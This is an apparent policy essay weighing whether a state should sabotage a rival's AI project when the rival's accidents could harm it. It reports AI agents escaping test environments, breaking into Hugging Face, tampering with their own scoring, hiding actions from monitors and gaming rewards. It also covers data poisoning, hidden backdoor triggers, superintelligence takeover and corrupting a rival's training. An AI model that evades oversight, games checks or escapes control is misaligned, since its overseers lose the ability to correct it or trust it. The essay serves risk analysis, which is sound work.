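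Jackson compares such accidents to fires and describes four scenarios for how serious they could become. In the mildest, the fires stay small and local, and the benefits of AI easily outweigh the damage. In the worst, which still falls short of human extinction, they spread so readily that countries repeatedly suffer from accidents that began elsewhere. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and leave little time to correct a mistake. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to banks or power grids would make such accidents more likely.

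In Jackson's worse scenarios, a country behind in AI would be especially badly placed, because it would suffer from other countries' accidents but have few gains from its own AI to offset them. Writers on sabotage often imagine the attacker as a country in this position. Such a country might suffer less total damage than the leader but find it harder to bear.

### A malfunctioning military system

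Armed forces point their weapons and sensors at other countries, so a fault in B's military AI could hurt A first. The Federation notes that AI systems already help choose targets and the timing of strikes. A wrong recommendation could kill people in A before anyone in B noticed the error. The fault might also harm B's allies, since their forces may rely on the same data and equipment.

The Federation is more concerned about how governments would react to a fault than about the fault itself. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and nobody fired. An AI system might give such a warning with great confidence, and people might be unable to trace how the system had reached it. An officer might also have less time to question the warning, especially if both sides had sped up their forces to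 keep pace with each other.

If B's system wrongly reported an attack and B moved its forces, A might think B was preparing to strike. B might also wrongly blame a malfunction on foreign hackers, and a record of sabotage by A would make that explanation more believable. An attack meant to protect A from a dangerous AI project could therefore increase A's exposure to a military accident.

A would be highly exposed here because it would be the likely target, and a nuclear war would devastate both countries. But even a fairly ordinary AI system could cause a false alarm if officials trusted it too much. Destroying the data centre where B was training its next model would do little about a faulty system that B's armed forces had already installed.

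### A superintelligence beyond anyone's control

The idea that A and B would suffer equally makes most sense for a superintelligence that nobody could control. Rendall and colleagues borrow the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of people building a hydroelectric dam who flood an anthill because it is in the way, not because they hate ants. People in A could be in a superintelligence's way as much as people in B.

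A border would offer little protection if the system could work through computers, machines and human helpers everywhere. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. The governments most likely to accept would be those with little to lose, perhaps including one that was falling behind B and had just attacked it for that reason. Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent. If so, good defences in A might delay the harm but not prevent it.

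Projects other than B's could also harm A. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes are likely to have enough computing power to build a superintelligence soon. But if one of them did build one and lost control of it, A would face the same danger even after attacking B.

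The Federation also describes a slower loss of control, in which societies gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that they understand less and less. A's exposure to this would depend mainly on its own choices. If its ministries, armed forces and companies all relied on AI, A could lose control even if B's project had never existed. If A kept people in charge of important decisions, it might escape much of the harm, though countries that had automated more could still put pressure on it. Sabotaging B's project would therefore do little to protect A from this kind of failure.

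### How global a loss of control would be

The Federation sorts opinion about AI's future into three camps. The first thinks today's AI is overhyped and worries more about fraud and wasted money. The second expects a powerful but manageable technology like steam or electricity, whose dangers come mostly from misuse, uneven adoption and careless deployment. The third expects AI to become increasingly autonomous and perhaps escape human control. A's exposure would be close to complete only in the third camp's worst cases.

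James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply answers the objection that the danger is too vague to be real, but it does not show that the danger is likely. The exposure share also remains uncertain, because it is hard to estimate how far the harm would travel without knowing what the system could do.

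Fearon also doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every measure a state might take to protect its nuclear weapons. He is writing about one country trying to disarm another, but his point has some bearing on an AI takeover. If governments could keep important forces and industries out of a system's reach, some governments might hold out while others fell, and A's exposure would depend on how well it had prepared. However, a system might not need to defeat an army if it could persuade or pay people to act on its behalf.

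Other sceptics doubt that AI would improve fast enough to get so far ahead. Rendall and colleagues count a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad among the strongest sceptical ones. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances, and that bottlenecks would slow AI's attempts to keep improving itself. If he is right, people would probably face a series of dangerous but beatable systems before an unbeatable one. An early failure in B might then do serious damage in some countries and very little in others, as NotPetya did. Steckler's doubts about a military takeover support the same conclusion.

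The evidence is inconclusive. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed it in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk to humanity or that it poses none. Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. AI agents did things nobody had asked for and reached systems their developer had meant to keep them away from. But human security teams, using AI tools of their own, found and stopped the agents within days after they entered Hugging Face.

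Some people expect defences like these to limit the damage from more capable systems too. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Jackson wants countries to prepare the equivalent of firebreaks, so that an accident in one company or network does not spread to the next. But OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to match its agents' abilities soon, which will help attackers as well as defenders. And a defence that works against agents looking for test answers may fail against a system that can plan around it.

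A government does not need to settle this dispute before it decides, but its decision depends heavily on its own estimate. Suppose a limited catastrophe in B would do A 1 unit of harm, while a complete loss of control would do it 100. In the worked example, B's carelessness could make A hold back only if a catastrophe would do A more than about 58 units of harm on average. A would therefore have to think that at least 57 per cent of the catastrophes B might cause would be complete losses of control. If A put the harm from a complete loss of control at 1,000 units, because it might mean extinction, about 6 per cent would be enough.

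## What an attack does to the safety of the system built afterwards

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a state sabotaged a rival's AI project and the rival then rebuilt it. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 hit commercial data centres, not a project to build an advanced AI system. To estimate B's accident risk after an attack, A would have to rely on indirect evidence from developers who were hurried or short of computing power and from experiments with flawed training data.

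### A rival that has lost time

Testing is an obvious thing for B to cut back on, because a system can work well enough to use before anyone has finished checking it.

AI developers can easily build faster than they can check their work, as happened at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts large numbers of practice tasks, called environments. Faulty environments can teach it to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms. Anthropic then froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per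 cent of those in use.

Nobody had attacked Anthropic, and it had already put a lot of effort into vetting, so a project trying to recover a lost year would probably let more faults through. But B could not recover the whole year by skipping safety work. The safety pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 mostly lasted between 11 days and six weeks, so skipping several would save a few months at most. Some checks also help the training itself succeed. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model because the model had learned to game its scores, and the problems the company found during the freeze included broken tasks.

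B's government might add to the pressure by relaxing its safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that fear of a rival already has this effect. He cites a failed proposal in the US Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Its supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose the race to China. Abiri thinks this fear leads to bad policy, partly because well-designed rules often slow companies down very little. If so, B would gain little by dropping such rules, but its officials might still drop them if they believed the rules were slowing its companies down.

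Some safeguards do take time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If B were in a hurry, it would have an incentive to skip such measures.

### A rival that has lost chips

Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. Suppose B has 120 units of computing power and uses 100 to run its AI agents and 20 to monitor them. If an attack destroyed 20 units, B could keep all its agents working by switching off the monitors. A larger attack would leave B with less computing power for all its work, and B might first cut research whose only benefit is preventing accidents.

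OpenAI made the opposite choice when its own research slowed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it had to move its most sensitive work into more secure computing environments, and it moved safety and alignment research first. But OpenAI still had all its chips and expected to resume the rest of its work soon. It also had no reason to think that a hostile government would damage those chips if OpenAI took too long.

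Having fewer chips could also force B to train a smaller system or to run fewer copies of it. An accident might then become more likely but do less damage.

### A flaw that the rival does not know about

Tampering can raise B's accident risk even if B cuts none of its safety work. If A's agents plant corrupt data and B does not notice, B may run all its planned tests and still trust a system it should not trust.

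In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

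The fault was mild. The model produced gibberish when it came across a particular phrase. The researchers did not know whether so few documents would work on much larger models, or could cause more dangerous behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer used.

Other experiments suggest that training a model on bad data about one subject can affect its behaviour far beyond that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a few selected questions and about 6 per cent of the time on a wider set, whereas the original model almost never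 did. The effect disappeared when the examples included an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as from the code.

The effect was weaker in several other models. OpenAI researchers later found that extra training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. B could do the same if it knew something was wrong. But Betley and colleagues also made a version of the model that misbehaved only when a certain cue appeared, and tests without the cue would probably have missed the problem.

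In 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment closer to the way companies train their best systems. It deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 flawed environments, most or all of which would have rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and give advice on building biological weapons when it thought this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less.

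Anthropic was studying its own mistakes rather than sabotage, and the attacks took place only in simulations. It also chose the 80 environments because they were flawed, so the result does not show how many bad environments an attacker would need to hide among thousands of good ones. In related work, the company found that training aimed at good behaviour could greatly reduce the cheating.

These findings suggest that A would find it hard to control the effects of tampering. A might try to make B's system fail at one military task and accidentally make it willing to do harm in general. A would have little chance to test the result, because it would not have B's system.

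### Why the rebuilt system might be safer

During a delay, B could learn from safety work done elsewhere. Competitors learned from each other quickly in 2026. OpenAI's account of its July break-in prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, where it discovered the breaches by its own models. Within weeks, Anthropic was also using details OpenAI had shared to design its simulations.

Developers can fix some faults quickly once they have seen them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests modelled on the July break-in. In these tests, a model could attempt a very hard task or attack the systems around it. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests. A newer model, Astra, never did. But OpenAI wrote the tests after it knew what had gone wrong, so they are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI also warns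 that safety may not improve as fast as AI's abilities.

An attack might also lead B to improve its security in ways that help contain its own system. In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with access to its models. Such measures make it harder for foreign hackers to steal or alter an AI system, and for the system itself to escape.

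On the other hand, a government frightened by sabotage would probably allow fewer outsiders to examine its work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. A government without such reviewers would have to find weaknesses like these itself.

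If B suspected tampering, it would presumably check its models more thoroughly. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not study the model's inner workings or its training data, failed. B's engineers would have full access to their own models, so they would be better placed than the fourth team.

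But a fault is easier to find when someone has said it exists. The misalignment behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents was severe, yet Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of it. Even a known fault can be hard to remove. In a 2024 study led by Anthropic, researchers planted harmful behaviours that appeared only in response to a cue, and standard safety training often failed to remove them. One method taught models to recognise the cue more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

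### Destroying chips and corrupting the system

After an attack on its chips, cooling or power supply, the rival knows what it has lost. Any rise in its accident risk then comes mostly from its own decisions about how to rebuild, which the attacker can try to influence. If the attacker has secretly corrupted the AI system instead, the rival cannot take extra care over a fault it has not found.

Hidden tampering may also not delay B at all. In the base case from the worked example, A expects to lose 27.6 if it leaves B alone. Suppose A plants a fault that raises B's accident risk from 0.1 to 0.3 without making the system any less useful. If B does not find the fault, it is as likely to finish first as before, and A's expected loss rises to 36.8. If B finds the fault, it spends time removing it, which lowers B's chance of finishing first from 0.6 to 0.5. B's accident risk returns to 0.1, and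 A's expected loss falls to 25.

On these numbers, A benefits only if B has at least a 78 per cent chance of finding the fault, even though the attack is meant to stay hidden.

Tampering that makes B's system perform badly would mostly delay B, since B would probably notice and return to an earlier copy. The danger to A comes mainly from a system that is still capable but has a fault its builders do not know about. A might not be able to predict which of these its tampering would produce.

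So corrupting the system leaves A more exposed to an accident than damaging the equipment does. Missiles can damage the equipment, but they are much more likely than a cyberattack to start a war. A government worried mostly about accidents would therefore have reason to prefer a cyberattack that disabled cooling or power and left the AI system alone.

### What developers did after accidents of their own

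The incidents of 2026 show how two leading developers responded to alarming failures while competing with each other. Neither was responding to sabotage, and two of the stoppages below were precautions that did not follow an incident.

| Developer and time | What it stopped | How long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Flawed environments came back once fixed |
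| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October, with the internet blocked |
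| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects continued |

OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, so the pause made its systems safer in at least some respects.

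Developers who stop to make repairs can still miss something important. After the summer pause, OpenAI strengthened its defences before restarting its largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a model in training found another way onto the internet through a configuration error.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November delay in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also puts these companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other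 staff will follow.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when the work begins. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because it told investors so in a document where a false statement would carry legal risk. A foreign government would have the same difficulty telling whether B had become more careful after an attack.

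These stoppages were all partial. Both companies kept selling their products throughout, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models on 17 November. Their willingness to pause still shows that a developer under competitive pressure can respond to a frightening failure with more care. It is weaker evidence about a victim of sabotage, because a developer learns from an accident that its own safeguards failed, but from sabotage that an enemy wants it to fall behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to give up a few weeks, whereas B would already have lost months against its will and might find a further delay much harder to accept.

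B might respond more like these companies if it mistook the sabotage for its own accident. It would then look for faults in its own work and might slow down to repair them. But B could quickly go from being cautious to rushing if it later discovered who was responsible.

### Chip controls as an imposed delay

In October 2022, the United States barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later and has since relaxed some of them. The controls slow Chinese developers without damaging anything they already have, so they give some idea of how an imposed delay affects safety without an attack.

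DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the first version of the rules. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes in detail how its engineers got more out of each chip but contains little about safety.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results of its tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The US government has an interest in such a finding. The test also measured resistance to misuse, not whether people could keep control of the model.

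Other published work suggests that Chinese developers have paid more attention to safety since the controls began. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The following July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. That September, DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature*, having added information on safety after reviewers asked for more.

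It is hard to tell whether the controls caused this increase or the weaknesses that remain. The controls began only a month before the release of ChatGPT, so there is almost no earlier record of comparable Chinese systems. Interest in AI safety was also growing in countries that had all the chips they wanted. Companies with plenty of chips can have poor safety practices too. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai grades in the D range for safety, and gave similar grades to Meta and xAI, which could buy the best chips available.

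The controls may not have imposed much of a delay either. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. Chinese companies could also learn from American models that already worked, which a leading project could not do after an attack.

The Chinese record shows that safety research can grow while developers are short of chips, but those developers had years to adapt to public rules. A project that lost its main data centre overnight would have much less time to adapt, and its developers would not know whether a replacement would survive.

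## How states have acted when a rival's accident could reach them

A government might sabotage a rival's project even if it knows that doing so could hurt its own country. No government has publicly described facing that choice over an AI project. The closest evidence comes from cases involving nuclear reactors and weapons, in which leaders sometimes explained why they attacked, waited or helped.

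### Bombing reactors before they start

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel expected to produce material for Iraqi nuclear weapons. The reactor had not started up, though France had already delivered some uranium fuel. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, and the dangerous radioactive products build up only once a reactor is running.

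The day after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel's government gave the risk of fallout as one reason for its timing. It said the reactor would have been working by September at the latest, and that bombing it then would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad and harmed people there. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, told reporters he would never have proposed a raid in those circumstances. Concern about fallout therefore led Israel to attack sooner.

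Israel itself had little to fear, since Baghdad is almost 900 kilometres from Jerusalem. Its stated concern was for Iraqi civilians, and irradiating a foreign capital would also have been a diplomatic disaster. Begin had another reason to hurry, because he faced an election on 30 June and his opponent, Shimon Peres, was against the raid. His government also had an interest in stressing how many lives its timing had saved, since it had to defend the attack to the world.

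In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria before it started up. Israeli officials later said that attacking a working reactor might have contaminated the Euphrates, which runs past the site.

In 1994, American officials planning a possible strike on North Korea's Yongbyon reactor considered the danger that it would release radioactivity. William Perry, then the defence secretary, and his colleague Ashton Carter later wrote that they were confident they could destroy the reactor without such a release. They worried much more about a war that could devastate South Korea.

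A government that copied Israel's timing would destroy B's data centre before B had trained a dangerous system. But nobody can predict the day an AI system will become dangerous, as engineers can with a reactor's start-up. The attacker would therefore probably have to act early, with little evidence that the project was a threat.

Israel avoided spreading fallout with its own bombs by attacking the Osirak reactor before it started. But that timing did not stop Iraq from turning to secret uranium enrichment after the raid, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb. If the victim of AI sabotage rebuilds carelessly, the harm would likewise come later, through the victim's own choices.

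### An operating reactor beside the Gulf

Iran's Russian-built Bushehr nuclear power station is on the Gulf coast. Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait get most of their drinking water from desalinated Gulf seawater. In March 2025 Qatar's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, warned that an attack on Iran's nuclear facilities could contaminate that water. He said an earlier Qatari study had found that the country would run out of water in three days, and that Qatar had built large reservoirs in response.

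Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Six days later it hit the unfinished reactor at Arak, which contained no nuclear material. An Israeli military spokesman said the same day that Israel had also struck the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but another official soon said the statement was a mistake. The head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, warned that an attack on the plant could cause a disaster like Chernobyl. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that a direct hit could release a great deal of radioactivity, and that cutting the plant's power lines could melt its core. Governments in the region had contacted him about the danger. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked the plant in that war.

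Israel said it wanted to avoid a nuclear disaster in a region where tens of millions of people live. Few of them were Israelis, because Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant is about 1,500 kilometres from Israel. The United States had more to lose, since its Fifth Fleet is headquartered in Bahrain, roughly 300 kilometres from the plant, and friendly governments depended on water from the Gulf. Russia had hundreds of workers at the site, and Vladimir Putin said Israel had promised to keep them safe.

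The attackers gave up little by sparing Bushehr, though. Russia supplies the plant's fuel and takes it back after use, so the plant would have been a poor source of material for a bomb. The attackers had much more to gain from bombing Natanz and Fordow, where Iran enriched uranium, and there they accepted the risk of a chemical and radioactive leak near the sites. They could bomb the enrichment sites and leave Bushehr alone, but a state facing B's most advanced AI project can't separate its targets this way, because it fears both domination and an accident from that one project.

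### Helping a rival to avoid accidents

In 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. These locks stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech in Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because a disobedient Soviet officer could launch a weapon and kill Americans even if Moscow had not ordered it. They shared only the idea, because knowing the design might help someone defeat the locks. The Soviet Union did put controls on its own weapons, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced that decision.

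On 30 September 1971, during talks on limiting nuclear arms, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. If an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, each had to tell the other at once and try to make the weapon harmless. They also had to warn each other about unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and planned missile tests in the other country's direction.

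In this case both governments were protecting themselves. Either could have started a war by mistaking an accident for an attack, and both knew roughly how much damage that war would do. The agreement also gave neither an obvious advantage, which made it easier to sign than a limit on weapons.

The United States began helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001, when officials feared that terrorists might get hold of one. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad of *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million on this help, including equipment to detect nuclear material and training for guards. Pakistan was an American partner at the time, so this is weaker evidence of how states treat rivals than the Soviet cases.

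The United States also considered offering Pakistan its locks for nuclear weapons but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. If A offered B software for monitoring AI agents, B would have similar suspicions, and better grounds for them if A had already sabotaged B's project. B could accept published research more easily because it could check the research and build its own tools.

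Critics of such help object that safer weapons are also more usable. Locks made it easier for the United States to justify keeping thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and a Pakistani government that trusted its locks might keep weapons assembled and closer to the front. Similarly, B might release an AI system sooner if A had helped make it reliable.

In the worked example, suppose A's help halves B's accident risk from 0.1 to 0.05, and A gives up nothing to provide it. If B's chance of finishing first stays at 0.6, A's expected loss falls from 27.6 to 25.8. But if the help also raises that chance above about 0.64, A ends up worse off. If A would lose only 10 from being dominated, instead of 40, B's chance could rise to about 0.79 before the help left A worse off. A government that mainly fears accidents therefore has much more reason to help than one that mainly fears being dominated.

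RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* suggests helping a rival oversee its own AI industry, for instance with technical advice or shared monitoring systems. In its model, two states may agree to hold back, but neither can directly see whether the other complies. A state that expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes has some reason not to cheat. However, this does not deter a state from cheating to reach AGI first, so the other state must be able to detect cheating. A rival that cannot monitor its own companies cannot prove that it is complying.

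Help from the likely target might also make sabotage less likely. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a country could share technology or be more open about its work, so that a worried rival has more to lose by attacking. Sharing and openness would do little for an attacker that feared an accident unless the openness extended to safety tests.

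### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings, and Iran replaced about 1,000 of the machines. By late September the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

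Stuxnet also infected computers at Bushehr, in Iran, where Russian engineers were preparing to start the reactor. Iran said the worm had infected staff members' computers but not the plant's main systems. In January 2011 Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, said that Stuxnet could have caused another Chernobyl there. This was probably an exaggeration, because the code was designed to disrupt only the equipment that ran Iran's centrifuges. Engineers did remove the reactor's fuel the following month, but Rosatom blamed a damaged pump.

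According to Sanger, President Obama considered ending the operation after the worm escaped from Natanz but let it continue, although he worried that other governments and hackers would use an American cyberattack to justify their own. The United States therefore accepted a vague future danger to get an immediate delay to Iran's programme.

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges is limited evidence of how a state would act if its sabotage could cause a catastrophe at home. A centrifuge accident in Iran could not have harmed Americans at home, and Stuxnet's designers could limit the damage elsewhere because they knew which equipment they were targeting. Someone who corrupts the training of an AI system has much less control over what the finished system will do.

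In March 2022, Russian troops fired on and captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, even though a large release of radiation could have reached Russia or Russian-held Crimea. But the Kremlin's reasoning isn't public, and its commanders may have trusted the thick reactor buildings to survive the fighting.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Before the United States and China discussed an incident channel, their leaders agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (RAND, *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks*, 2025). CNAS (2026) notes that prospects for talks improved in May 2026, when the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told officials to arrange further meetings.

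After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The name reflects an agreement to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had discussed with Chinese officials the dangers of AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and of cyberattacks by non-state groups. Either country could suffer these harms without the other intending them.

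In 2024, a Chinese government standards committee had already warned in a safety framework that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to take control from people. At the White House, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He also opposed new rules that might slow AI down, though he accepted that American authorities could step in when needed.

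The announcement did not specify what would count as an incident or which agencies would run the channel. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the governments would probably use the channel if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

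Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Even then, a company might be as slow to recognise an incident as OpenAI was in July. Triolo also thinks the channel would survive only if it protected sensitive information. A report that B's system has escaped could help A stop it, but might also show A how to attack B.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as still under development.

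The channel resembles the 1971 agreement in purpose, but the Americans and Soviets had defined the events they would report, and both knew what counted as a nuclear explosion. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable definition of a serious AI incident. They have treated the danger as a reason to talk, which commits them to little, and neither has publicly promised not to interfere with the other's AI projects.

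Secret sabotage could also undermine the channel. Suppose A had corrupted B's system, and B later reported that the system was behaving strangely. A might know what was wrong, but A could not explain without admitting to the attack. If A kept quiet, the resulting accident could reach it too.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also asked people to act out the decision whether to attack a rival's AI project. In *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND describes Breakwater, a game built to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND calls its findings from the early games initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real governments would attack.

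RAND's earlier "Cyber Surprise" exercise comes closer to a case in which one country's AI accident could harm another. Faster, Please's *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025, in which experts and some former senior officials played the US president's security advisers. The players were told that China had an AI system that could find and repair weaknesses in software, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks. In the scenario, cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. The players could not tell whether China had ordered the attacks, had lost control of its AI, or had nothing to do with them.

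Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it was lost. Several feared that waiting would leave the United States permanently weaker. But if the AI had escaped, an attack might have hindered the people best placed to stop it.

In another exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It proved important to work out who or what was responsible. The players in these exercises faced no real consequences for their choices, and RAND wrote the scenarios to force difficult decisions. Even so, a real government watching from outside could easily be as uncertain as the players in "Cyber Surprise" were.
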